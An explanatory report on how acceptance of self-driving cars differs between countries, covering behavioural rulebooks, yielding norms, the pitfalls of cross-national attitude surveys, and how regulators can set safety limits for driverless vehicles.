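# How acceptance of autonomous machines' behaviour differs between countries

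## What has to be decided, and what counts as acceptance

Autonomous machines, of which self-driving cars are the best known, move and act among people without a person steering them. People in different countries differ in how much danger they tolerate from such machines, who they expect to give way, who they blame after a crash and, when researchers ask, whose lives they would protect. These differences matter because companies now develop a vehicle in one country and put it on the road in another. Researchers have studied cars far more than delivery robots or other machines.

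Drivers in some countries normally stop for anyone waiting at a marked crossing, while in others they usually keep going and pedestrians wait for a gap. If a self-driving car tuned in the first kind of country is used in the second and stops for a man at a crossing without traffic lights, he may well stay at the kerb because cars don't usually stop for him, and the drivers behind will start to hoot. A car tuned in the second kind of country and used in the first would keep going, and a man at the crossing would step out in front of it because he is used to cars stopping.

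Waymo, an American company that is part of Alphabet, is doing something close to this in London, where it is preparing a driverless taxi service. According to Waymo (2026), local staff first drove its cars for tens of thousands of miles on London roads, engineers trained the software in a simulated London, and the software then began to drive with a specialist behind the wheel. In *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, told Koopman that even sirens vary from city to city, and that a flashing or solid light can mean different things in different cities.

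### The machine and its rules

An autonomous vehicle is one that drives itself, within stated conditions, without a human supervising it. The usual scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with levels from 0 to 5. Up to level 2 the system only assists, and the plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a good test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." At level 3 a person must take over when the system requests it. At level 4 the car needs no human help within its stated conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere.

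A robotaxi is an autonomous vehicle that carries paying passengers, though newspapers use the word more loosely. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the London cars, which run on Wayve's software and Uber's app, hold private hire licences, so the law requires a human in them. They are therefore not yet robotaxis under the definition used here.

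Rules on driver-assistance systems in EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, state that such systems may not fully comply with traffic rules, because traffic rules are complex and vary between countries. The driver's continued involvement is meant to compensate for this. A driver who crosses a border can watch what the locals do and copy them. When a car has no driver, engineers have to decide in advance what it will do, or at least how it will adapt. Those decisions form its behavioural specification, the written rules and numerical settings that fix how a machine acts, such as when it yields and how closely it follows.

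In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy propose specifying a car's behaviour with a rulebook, which is a ranked set of rules. Each rule is a function that gives every possible course of events a number, which is zero if the car keeps the rule and higher the worse the car breaks it. Course of events A is at least as good as course B if, for every rule the car breaks more badly in A than in B, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less badly in A.

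Suppose the car at the crossing has three rules: do not hurt anyone, give way to people who are waiting, and do not lose time. Stopping takes four seconds and breaks neither of the first two rules. Driving past the waiting man loses no time and hurts nobody as long as he stays put, but it breaks the second rule. The car stops if giving way ranks above saving time and drives on if the order is reversed, although the rule against hurting people comes first either way. Two countries could therefore agree completely about safety and still want the car to behave differently, because they disagree about whether giving way matters more than saving time.

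Some differences require only a change to a local parameter, which is a setting in a behavioural specification that may take a different value in each country. The minimum gap between the car and an obstacle is a natural candidate. Censi and colleagues suggest learning it from data, so that the car adapts to the local driving culture while the safety rules keep priority.

### Four decisions

The first decision at the crossing is how fast the car should approach. A car that reacts in half a second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 9 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing down for everyone who stands near a kerb would protect the few who step out without looking but delay everybody else. Any approach speed above a crawl therefore implies some acceptable risk, meaning the rate of harm from a machine that people or regulators are willing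 to allow.

International rules set a common minimum standard. In January 2026 a UN working party adopted a draft whose central principle, as quoted by the European information site Connected Automated Driving, is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for such systems in June. The accompanying UN Regulation is not yet in force, because a notice dated 30 July gives the contracting parties six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The principle does not by itself settle how much risk is unreasonable, or whether a driver considered careful in one country would be considered careful in another.

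Another question is who goes first. A yielding norm is the shared local expectation of who gives way to whom, and it may differ from traffic law. For example, the law can give pedestrians priority at a crossing where drivers habitually go first. A car that always waits can be a nuisance or even a hazard, and the draft UN rules address "unreasonable disruption" of traffic. Regulators are still working out what the phrase covers. A British proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would make clear that slowing for traffic lights or waiting at an unprotected turn is normal interaction, even though other road users have to adjust their speed. Waiting for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross is harder to classify.

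Some crashes will happen whatever the vehicle's settings. An unavoidable-harm scenario is an imagined crash in which the vehicle can only choose who is hurt. For example, a child runs out too late for the car to stop, and there is a cyclist in the only space to swerve into. Censi and colleagues propose a rule that scores the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car brakes as hard as it can even when it cannot avoid the collision. This is certainly better than a rule that only records whether a collision happened, but it isn't neutral, because counting all bodies alike means giving children no priority.

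Finally, someone has to be held responsible when an autonomous vehicle crashes. Blame attribution is how people divide responsibility for a harm among the machine, user, maker, operator and victim, and it may differ from how the law divides it. According to a London Assembly briefing, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is liable when an autonomous vehicle commits a driving offence, though much of the detail is still to come in secondary legislation.

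Fault can also affect how the car drives. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot stop for an obstacle in its lane and can avoid it only by swerving into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook ranks collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. If two countries assign fault differently, the same rulebook can produce different manoeuvres.

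Engineers can write any of these orderings into software, but they have no special authority to choose one. Censi and colleagues think that, ideally, national regulations based on public discourse would set the priorities. That makes it important to know what the public in each country accepts, but the terms used to describe acceptance don't have fixed meanings.

### Four things called acceptance

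Many studies of acceptance never define it, as Eisenmann, Seibert and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptance and Diffusion of Connected and Automated Driving in Japan and Germany*, complain, and this makes their results hard to compare. Fleischer, Schippl and colleagues, in *Social Acceptance of Automated Driving*, suggest asking two things of any such claim: who is accepting, and what exactly they are accepting. For a self-driving car, researchers use the one word for at least four different attitudes:

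- Willingness to ride: would you get into one, or buy one?
- Comfort beside the machine: are you at ease walking, cycling or driving near one?
- Support for permitting it: should the authorities let it operate here?
- Approval of a particular manoeuvre: was it right to stop, or to pull out, just then?

The same person can accept autonomous vehicles in one sense and not in another. Eisenmann and colleagues report that an interviewee in Japan liked driving and had no need of an autonomous vehicle, but thought they would be useful for old people and those who cannot drive. A woman with that view might refuse to ride in a robotaxi because she would rather drive, but want the city to permit them because her father has given up his licence and is stuck at home. She might also be nervous when one comes up behind her bicycle. When one stops for her at a crossing, she might think it did the right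 thing, but be annoyed the next morning when she is driving behind one that has stopped for somebody who isn't crossing.

A researcher who asked her only the first question would count her as an opponent of the technology, while one who asked only the third would count her as a supporter. If the first researcher worked in Germany and the second in Japan, their papers could show a difference between the countries that came entirely from the questions. The reverse could also happen with a man who takes a robotaxi home every Friday but wants robotaxis kept off the street where his children play.

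Buying or riding also reflects a decision at a single moment. Fleischer and colleagues point out that people reverse such decisions, giving up a product after bad experiences or accepting it after watching their neighbours use it, so a first ride is weak evidence of lasting acceptance. They would also say that people accept a machine if they never use it but let others use it nearby.

### What people say and what they do

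A stated preference is what people say they would want or do, as opposed to what researchers observe them doing. Most research on autonomous vehicles has had to rely on stated preferences because, as Fleischer and colleagues explain, there is no behaviour to observe where the technology has not arrived. Researchers instead use people's declared willingness to buy or use it.

The substitute has known weaknesses. A ride takes money and perhaps some nerve, while saying yes takes neither. People who have never seen the machine also have to imagine it, and they may imagine different things. Fleischer and colleagues found in their interviews that people often respond less to the technology than to what they expect to come with it, such as a better bus service in their village. A questionnaire rarely shows what a respondent had in mind.

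Observed behaviour is also an imperfect measure of acceptance. Ride counts cover only people who live where the service runs and can afford it. A pedestrian who steps back from a robotaxi may be frightened, polite or not in a hurry. Researchers have almost no behaviour to observe in unavoidable-harm scenarios, because drivers in real emergencies seldom have time to choose, so they rely almost entirely on stated preferences. They can observe yielding directly at crossings, and where they have counted it, the counts deserve more weight than the questionnaires.

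### What a country's average leaves out

In an invented example, researchers ask people in two countries to rate, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be walking near an autonomous vehicle. The average is 5 in the first country and 6 in the second, and in both the answers roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5. The second country is more accepting on average, but if you pick one person at random from each, the person from the first country will be the more comfortable of the two about 39 times in 100.

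Statisticians express this as the between-country share of variance, which is the proportion of the total variation in answers that lies between countries rather than between people in the same country. In the invented example, with equal numbers of people from each country, the share is about 4%. A share that small can still matter to a company choosing a default setting for millions of encounters, but knowing the next pedestrian's country barely helps predict what that person will do.

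Fleischer and colleagues insist that collective acceptance is more than a summary of individual attitudes, because companies, local communities and regulatory authorities also accept or reject things themselves. For example, a city can refuse a service that most of its residents would be happy to ride in.

National samples differ not only in culture but also in traffic law, roads, wealth and how much people have seen of the technology. Eisenmann and colleagues stress that automated vehicles enter mature transport systems with their own infrastructure, laws and habits. They describe Japan as combining dense cities where people drive little with thinly populated mountain areas where they drive a lot, and Germany as having medium densities and average European car use. Any of these factors could contribute to a difference between the two national averages. Wealth has a less visible effect, because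 it changes what people compare a robotaxi with. Someone who can afford a safe modern car has a different alternative in mind from someone who rides an old motorcycle.

Exposure to autonomous vehicles is especially uneven. Several American and Chinese cities already have driverless passenger services, but the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that Europe had none as of October 2026. Some people have encountered the vehicles for years in pilot zones, where governments permit them to operate under special conditions, while others know them only from the news.

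How a developer should respond depends on the cause of the difference. If people in the second country are uneasy because the cars are new to them, the unease may fade within a year or two, and a permanent local setting would be a mistake. If the cause is narrow streets without pavements, the setting should depend on the type of street rather than the country. If the law differs, the car has to change its behaviour as soon as it crosses the border. Only a lasting difference in what people expect of each other calls for a cultural parameter in the strict sense, and comparing national averages cannot identify such a difference.

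Regulators often have to rely on evidence gathered elsewhere. The national government can permit a driverless passenger service in London only if Transport for London, the city's transport authority, consents. The London Assembly's transport committee noted that operators base their safety claims on studies in American cities, and it remained unconvinced that the results would apply to London's complex road network. The committee also wanted Transport for London to consider delays to buses, access for disabled passengers and the safety of people on foot. Regulators cannot settle these questions by surveying how many Londoners would take a ride.

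Pedestrians can't opt out of self-driving cars by declining to ride in them, because the cars can drive down their street without their consent. Yet Fleischer and colleagues observe that many representative surveys mainly ask people whether they would buy or use one. What matters to pedestrians is whether they feel safe beside the car and whether it did the right thing when they wanted to cross.

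## Measuring attitudes in several countries

International surveys conflict even on how people feel about riding in an autonomous vehicle. In one survey, Indonesians were among the keenest customers, but in another about a year later, they were among the most frightened people in the world. Differences in how the researchers asked, and whom they asked, are a more likely explanation than a collapse in Indonesian opinion within a year.

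### What a usable comparison requires

Small changes in a survey question can change the result considerably. According to Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds*, 13% of people in six European countries would trust an autonomous car enough to take a trip with no driver at the wheel. Yet in the same survey, 63% of Spaniards and 34% of Britons would travel in an autonomous car. These figures can't be answers to the same question, because with equal samples the six-country average would be at least 16%, even if nobody in the other four countries agreed. Perhaps only the first question specified that there would be no driver. A survey question therefore has to state whether anyone is at the wheel, and whether it is about feeling safe in the car, using it or buying it.

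Researchers also need comparable samples. Ideally, every adult in each country has a known chance of selection. Many surveys instead use online panels, whose members answer questionnaires for small rewards, and these leave out everyone who is offline. The polling company Gallup carries out the World Risk Poll for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. The foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe in self-driving cars* reports that people with internet access are at least nine percentage points more likely to feel safe than people with the same level of education but no access. Suppose half of a country is online, and 35% of those people would feel safe, compared with 25% of the rest. The true figure is 30%, but an online panel will give 35%. The panel makes no such error in a country where everybody is online, so a comparison of the two countries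 will overstate acceptance in the less connected one by five percentage points.

Even a simple word like "comfortable" can be hard to translate. German has one word for a comfortable armchair (*bequem*) and another for feeling at ease (*wohl*), so a translator who uses *bequem* in a question about self-driving cars is asking about the seats instead of how respondents feel about being driven by a machine. A careful team has two people translate independently, settles the differences and then tests the result on a few respondents.

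Even a perfect translation leaves the problem of how people use the scale. Some people avoid the ends of any scale, while others like to agree with whatever is in front of them, and these habits differ between countries. Statisticians deal with this under the name of measurement invariance, which means that the same underlying attitude produces the same answers everywhere. The test requires several questions about the same attitude. For each question the usual model is

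answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

A question's loading is how steeply the answer rises as the attitude becomes more favourable, and its intercept is what a person with an attitude of zero would answer. Researchers check whether the same questions belong together in every country (configural invariance), whether the loadings are equal (metric invariance) and whether the intercepts are equal (scalar invariance). National averages can be compared only if all three conditions hold. If people in one country add half a point out of politeness when asked whether they "would feel safe", but not when asked whether they would buy the car, the intercept of the first question will be higher in that country, and the test of scalar invariance will show the difference.

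An invariance test can't distinguish a more favourable attitude from, say, politeness that adds half a point to every answer. Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements helps, because people who agree with everything then contradict themselves. Researchers can also ask everyone to rate the same short description of a ride, which shows how people in each country use the rating scale. A survey with only one question about driverless cars can't be tested for invariance.

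Finally, countries differ in who lives there. If young people are keener on autonomous machines everywhere, a country with a young population will look keener even if its people have typical views for their age. Researchers can allow for this if they record enough about each person. For example, *Cross-country differences in willingness to use conditionally automated driving systems* (2025) uses a survey of 7,896 people in eight countries to relate willingness to affinity for technology, driving skills and perceptions of surrounding traffic. Differences between countries can remain after such adjustments. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies are more trusting of AI in general than people in advanced ones, even after controlling for age and education.

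### One question in 29 countries

The best recent data on attitudes to driverless cars come from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research institutes ask people in their own countries the same questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed the answers of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, South Africa, the Philippines and much of Europe. China and the United Kingdom were not included, an unfortunate gap because both have many decisions to make about robotaxis.

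In ISSP's *Final Source Questionnaire 2024 Digital Societies I* (2023), people rate how they would personally feel about "being driven in a driverless car" on a scale from 0, "totally uncomfortable", to 10, "totally comfortable". Bautista and colleagues count 0 to 3 as uncomfortable, 4 to 6 as the middle and 7 to 10 as comfortable, which puts 57% of people in the uncomfortable group. People in Japan and South Korea are more comfortable than those in most other countries, people in the Philippines are the least comfortable, and people in the United States are less comfortable than average.

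The share of Americans counted as uncomfortable depends on where the scale is cut. Before weighting, 1,566 Americans gave a number, and 711 of them (45%) chose 0. Counting 0 to 3 as uncomfortable gives 66%, while stopping at 2 would give 58% and including everyone below the midpoint of 5 would give 72%. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) used a different scale and found that 43% would be "not at all" comfortable and a further 28% "not too" comfortable. The two surveys were about two years apart, and in each more than 40% of Americans chose the least comfortable answer.

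The ISSP data have some weaknesses:

- There is only one question about driverless cars, so nobody can test it for invariance.
- The question about cars comes shortly after one about machines taking people's jobs. If job fears spill over into the next few answers, they will do so most in the countries where people fear for their jobs.
- The questionnaire is meant for people to fill in alone, but some countries may use interviewers and adapt the wording. People may give more polite answers to an interviewer than to a form.
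- Fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026.

The fieldwork dates are probably the most serious of these problems. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Capstick, 2025) reproduces a yearly American Automobile Association survey in which the share of people afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then fell to 61% by January 2025. If American opinion can move 13 points in a year, two countries with the same history of opinion could rank far apart in the ISSP just because one did its fieldwork earlier.

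### A small share and a large gap

Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variance in answers to the driverless-car question and two others. This is easy to misread as meaning that countries hardly differ.

The figure comes from a multilevel logistic model. If p is the proportion of people in a country who are uncomfortable, the model is

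ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + u

where b is the overall level and u is that country's departure from it. The departures follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. The model also treats each person as having some continuous degree of discomfort, and counts the person as uncomfortable once it passes a threshold. Within a country this discomfort follows a logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The between-country share is therefore

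s² / (s² + 3.29)

If the share is 6%, s² is 0.06 × 3.29 / 0.94, or 0.21, and s is about 0.46. An average of 57% uncomfortable corresponds to ln(0.57 / 0.43), or 0.28. A country one standard deviation below that is at −0.18, which converts back to 46% uncomfortable, and a country one standard deviation above is at 0.74, or 68%. A share of 6% is therefore compatible with a gap of 22 points between two fairly ordinary countries, and about a third of countries should lie outside that range. The range changes little if the share is 5% (47% to 67%) or 7% (45% to 69%).

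The ISSP question about jobs provides an example from real survey data of countries differing widely even though most of the variation is within them. Bautista and colleagues report that about 43% of people in Finland worry that machines will take over many jobs, compared with 68% in the United States and 82% in the Philippines. That is a range of 39 points, yet more than 93% of the variation in answers is between people in the same country.

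Someone planning a robotaxi service would find that 54% of adults in one country are not uncomfortable, compared with 32% in the other. If one person were picked at random from each country, the two would still be in the same group, uncomfortable or not, about half the time.

The true share is likely to be somewhat higher than the model's estimate. Someone who ticks 3 today might tick 5 next week, and the model treats that variation as a difference between individuals. It can't be separated out when each person answers only one question, once.

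### Surgeons and other robots

ISSP respondents also rated, on the same scale, how they would feel about a robot performing a medical operation on them. About half were uncomfortable, somewhat fewer than for the driverless car, even though surgery is more frightening. A possible explanation is that people have operations because they need them and may imagine a surgeon standing by, whereas a driverless car replaces something most adults think they do well.

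Asking both questions also helps show whether people in a country tend to give low scores in general. Bautista and colleagues found that Americans are more uncomfortable than average with driverless cars but close to the average on robotic surgery. A general tendency would have lowered both scores, so it can't explain this pattern. Americans seem to be uncomfortable with the cars in particular, or with what they have heard about them.

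Japan and South Korea are comfortable with both machines, while the Philippines has the highest concern about cars, surgery and jobs. These patterns could reflect real attitudes, but they could also reflect habits of answering. "Very worried" is the first option on the jobs question and "totally uncomfortable" is at the left-hand end of the other two, so a tendency to tick whatever comes first would make a country look anxious about everything. The World Risk Poll provides independent evidence for the Philippines. In response to a yes-or-no question about whether they would feel safe in a self-driving car, 88% of Filipinos said they would not, the highest figure in any country.

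Attitudes to other robots also depend on the job. Hale (2026), in *People are warming up to robots at work*, reports that public support is growing but varies with the use, the respondent's age and the region, and remains low for caring roles. A company that wants to introduce a delivery robot therefore can't assume that a country's figure for driverless cars also applies to delivery robots.

### How a ranking turns upside down

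Indonesia and Sweden are the clearest case of a reversal. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Majority of world's population feel self-driving cars are unsafe* reports that the 2021 World Risk Poll covered 125,000 people in 121 countries. Gallup asked people to imagine that computers could drive cars within a few years, then asked whether they would feel safe in a car with nobody driving. In Sweden 40% said they would, one of the highest figures in the world, though Denmark's was higher at about 45%. In Indonesia 86% said they would not, so at most 14% said they would.

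Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues (2022), in *Profiling the Enthusiastic, Neutral, and Sceptical Users of Conditionally Automated Cars*, surveyed 18,631 drivers in 17 countries in 2019 and 2020. They classed 74% of the Indonesian drivers as enthusiasts and 1% as sceptics, compared with 23% and 29% of the Swedish drivers.

The two groups of researchers asked about different cars and different attitudes. Nordhoff and colleagues described a level 3 vehicle, with pedals, a steering wheel and a driver ready to take over. They averaged people's agreement with two statements, one about intending to use such a car some day and the other about planning to buy one when it goes on sale. Someone who wants the latest car may well agree with both statements and still be frightened by a car with no one in the driver's seat.

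The samples were also very different. Nordhoff and colleagues used online panels and excluded people who almost never drive. Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2021) analyse the same survey in *Drivers' Intentions to Use Different Functionalities of Conditionally Automated Cars*. They report that household income and education had similar distributions across the 17 countries, and that respondents in poorer countries were more likely than those in richer ones to have driver-assistance systems in their cars. This can hardly be true of Indonesian or Indian drivers as a whole. The panels evidently reached a prosperous minority with new cars, and Louw and colleagues found that people who have such systems are generally keener on automation.

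Internet access alone can't explain the reversal. In the World Risk Poll, people with and without it differ by around ten points, while the two Indonesian figures are at least 60 points apart. Most of that difference must have come from the type of car, the question and how drivers were selected, probably together with the answer scale. Nordhoff and colleagues offered only favourable statements, and agreeing with those is an easy way to be polite. They cite an earlier factor analysis in which the two statements had loadings of 0.88 and 0.80. This shows that the statements belong together, but not that Indonesians and Finns use the scale in the same way.

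All this makes the most striking result of the driver survey hard to interpret. Louw and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.91 between a country's GDP per person and its average intention to use automated driving, so intention was generally higher in poorer countries. Nordhoff and colleagues write at one point that poorer countries were less enthusiastic, but their percentages show the reverse. Intention also rises with the rate of road deaths, with a correlation of 0.74. Louw and colleagues suggest that people used to dangerous roads may think less of the added risk, or may hope that automation will make the roads safer. That is plausible, but the richer panels and the habit of agreeing would produce the same correlation. The timing of the survey might also produce it, since most of the poorer countries were surveyed in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and most of the richer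 ones a year earlier.

Even within a single survey, the ranking can depend on which answers one adds up. *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI)* (2024), a survey report from the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, covers 21 countries, and China is one of them. Voronoi's *Which Countries Trust Self-Driving Cars the Most?* gives its results for self-driving cars, of which these are a selection:

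| Trust in self-driving cars (%) | Not at all | A little | A lot | A great deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 10 | 35 | 47 | 8 |
| India | 14 | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Indonesia | 16 | 54 | 23 | 6 |
| Japan | 21 | 65 | 12 | 2 |
| Germany | 41 | 40 | 15 | 4 |
| United States | 51 | 30 | 13 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 34 | 10 | 4 |

China ranks fourth of the 21 countries, well behind India, if only "a great deal" of trust is counted, but first, with 55%, if "a lot" is counted too. (Voronoi's commentary gives 60%, which doesn't match its own table.) Japan's rank changes much more depending on the measure. It ties with the United Kingdom near the bottom of the list, with 14% giving one of the two trusting answers. But only 21% of Japanese respondents have no trust at all, compared with 52% of British respondents, and by that measure Japan is the sixth most favourable country.

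Japanese respondents who report "a little" trust may feel exactly that, or they may just prefer moderate answers, as the 53% who were neutral in the driver survey might suggest. Researchers could find out by checking whether the same people also choose moderate answers on subjects where opinion is known to be strong.

News can also distort a comparison. *Understanding acceptance of autonomous vehicles in Japan, UK, and Germany* (2022) surveyed 1,000 people online in each country, all from two regions. It found the Japanese broadly positive about a society that depends on autonomous vehicles, the British neutral and the Germans negative, and attributed the differences to culture. But on 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the first such death, which was reported worldwide. The Japanese answered in January 2017, before the crash; the British from 16 to 22 March 2018,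 the week it happened; and the Germans at the end of 2018, after months of coverage. Attitudes were more negative in each later survey. Culture may still be part of the explanation, but this design can't separate its effect from that of the crash.

Knowledge doesn't have a consistent effect either. In the three-country study, people who said they knew autonomous vehicles well were less accepting, whereas Nordhoff and colleagues found that enthusiasts knew more. The first result is based on people's own opinion of their knowledge, and the second on their answers to questions about what the car can do. Neither result shows much about the effect of riding in an autonomous vehicle, so that evidence has to come from places where robotaxis operate.

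### Differences that keep turning up

A difference between countries is more credible if it appears across different questions, samples and years, as Britain's wariness has recently. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, a poll of November 2026, the British were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Insurance Age's *Allianz* reports on a survey by the German insurer of more than 8,000 people in seven European countries, where 71% of people in the UK agreed with statements of concern, against 64% of Germans. People who tend to agree with any statement would look worried in this survey rather than keen, so the British result doesn't depend on one direction of wording. Britain also had the highest outright distrust of all 21 countries in the GPO-AI figures.

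The gap between Britain and the United States is smaller. In two polls, YouGov found that 79% of Britons and 74% of Americans had little or no trust in driverless taxis. With about 1,000 people in each poll, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points, only slightly less than the five-point gap found. If price and convenience were the same, 85% of Britons and 78% of Americans would choose a human driver.

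However, British wariness may be fairly new. The three-country study cites a European Commission survey from September 2019 in which 45% of people in the UK were willing to use an autonomous vehicle, compared with 43% in Germany and 37% in France. Safety is also not the only concern. Jervis (2026) writes in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that the British fear job losses most. Making the cars brake more gently would not address that fear. The wariness may also have as much to do with AI as with cars, since YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* describes a similar pattern in attitudes to AI in general.

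In Europe, Danes had the highest proportion feeling safe in the World Risk Poll and the highest proportion willing to use autonomous vehicles, 57%, in the European Commission's survey. Germans were relatively wary in the driver survey and the three-country study, but the British were warier than the Germans in the newer surveys.

Japan is not among the countries with the most refusals on any question. Japanese respondents were comfortable compared with those in other ISSP countries, positive in the three-country study, neutral in the driver survey and only slightly trusting in GPO-AI. These results suggest that few Japanese people reject the cars outright and few are excited about them. Japan is also a reason not to use attitudes to AI as a substitute for attitudes to the cars. Capstick notes that in a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, people in several Asian countries were more excited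 and less nervous about AI products than people in English-speaking countries, but Japan was an exception.

The Chinese are favourable in both large surveys of driverless cars that include them. Only 1% were sceptics in the driver survey, and in GPO-AI 10% had no trust at all in the cars. *The benefits of autonomous driving are increasingly being seen*, an older survey by the car-parts maker Continental, also found clear majorities in Asia convinced that the cars would be safer and save time, compared with about half of Europeans. It is less clear how much of this approval is specific to the cars, since people who feel safe in traffic and think well of AI could be expected to favour driverless cars too. Zhang (2026), in *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap*, reports that 94% of Chinese road users feel safe in their everyday travel, and Capstick reports that 83% of Chinese people think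 AI products do more good than harm.

The evidence that people in poorer countries are keener is mixed. The driver survey and much of GPO-AI support it, but the five countries with the most people who would feel unsafe in the World Risk Poll were the Philippines, Gabon, Zambia, Paraguay and Indonesia, and the Philippines is also the most uncomfortable country in the ISSP data. Both results may be right, but about different people. A carmaker selling level 3 cars to well-off drivers in Jakarta can reasonably rely on the driver survey, while a robotaxi company that hopes to carry everyone else should expect many of them to refuse to ride.

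## Setting how safe the vehicle must be

Some people who would refuse to ride in a driverless car today would ride in a safer one, so regulators have to decide how safe the cars must be. They can state this requirement in at least four ways, which allow very different cars on dangerous roads even though they can sound interchangeable.

### Four ways to write a limit

An absolute limit is a fixed rate of harm, such as one death per billion kilometres, that the vehicle may not exceed anywhere. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* borrows this approach from European railways, which share common limits on dangerous technical failures. Engineers like a fixed number because they can divide the permitted failures among the car's main subsystems. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated driving gave a figure of one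 death per ten million hours of operation, though only as an indication. This equals 2 deaths per billion kilometres at an average of 50 km/h.

A relative limit is a multiple of human safety, for example "four times as safe as the average driver". Setting one requires a trustworthy figure for how safely humans drive on the same kinds of road. The multiple can also serve as a margin for error. In Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues for about ten times the safety of the average human, because developers can't simulate situations they haven't thought of.

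British law and the new UN rules instead compare the vehicle with a careful and competent driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, this is already the legal benchmark for judging human drivers in Britain. This standard is stricter than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The EU, Germany, Japan and the UK belong to the agreement under which the UN issues such regulations. China and the United States do not, so they would have to write the standard into their own rules to adopt it.

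The term "careful and competent driver" still has to be defined. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, does this with a list of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, held six workshops for the British government and found that people often thought "careful and competent" ambiguous. They liked the term better once they understood that it meant better than average. The British standard isn't final, and BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the statement of safety principles to go before Parliament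 in 2027.

The last kind of limit is a net reduction in harm. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the principles must also seek to make the country's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. Germany's ethics commission similarly said in 2017 that the cars should be deployed only if proven safer than human drivers, but it did not specify by how much. Applying this kind of limit requires an estimate of what would have happened without the vehicles. Suppose a robotaxi causes 2 deaths per billion kilometres and human drivers cause 4. If all its passengers would otherwise have gone by car, it halves the deaths. If half of them would have taken a bus, at 0.5 deaths per billion kilometres, the travel it replaces has an average rate of 2.25, so it reduces deaths by only 11%. Total harm can also fall while the risk to one group rises, so the draft British principles rule out any disproportionate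 increase in risk to a particular group of road users.

Other countries' laws and guidelines also set no numerical safety target. Japan's transport ministry said in its 2018 guidelines that automated vehicles should cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable injuries or deaths. American vehicle-safety law is meant to protect the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents.

The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target, mainly because British fleets will be too small for statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than 1 death per billion kilometres, a fleet would have to cover 3 billion kilometres without a death, which would take a thousand cars 30 years at 100,000 km a year each. Smaller improvements take even more driving to prove. If human drivers cause 4 deaths per billion kilometres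 and the car causes 3.6, a fleet would have to cover roughly 70 billion kilometres to have an even chance of showing that the car is safer.

Examiners can usefully test behaviour before a car carries passengers. But the department has to assume that a car which behaves like a careful driver in the tests will also kill as few people as a careful driver would. Nobody can check that until the cars have been on the road for years.

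### Relative and absolute limits in two countries

The choice between these limits matters most when countries start from different levels of danger. In this invented example, human drivers cause 4 deaths per billion kilometres in country A and 16 in country B. Drunk, distracted and reckless drivers do a fifth of the driving in both countries, but cause 40% of the deaths in A and 60% in B. Careful drivers therefore cause 3 deaths per billion kilometres in A (60% of the deaths in 80% of the driving) and 8 in B.

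| Deaths allowed per billion km | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute limit of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four times as safe as the average driver | 1 | 4 |
| No worse than a careful driver | 3 | 8 |
| Net reduction, if the car replaces average driving | Below 4 | Below 16 |

In country A, requiring a car to be four times as safe as the average driver is the same as allowing at most 1 death. In country B, allowing at most 1 death means the car must be sixteen times as safe as the average driver.

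A developer now offers a car that causes 2 deaths per billion kilometres in A and 6 in B, where the roads are worse. It passes the careful-driver test in both countries but fails both stricter limits. If it replaced human drivers for 10 billion kilometres a year in each country, it would save 20 lives a year in A and 100 in B. The absolute limit therefore does more harm in B, where the car would save more lives. The developer may be unable to meet that limit there, because part of the danger comes from the roads.

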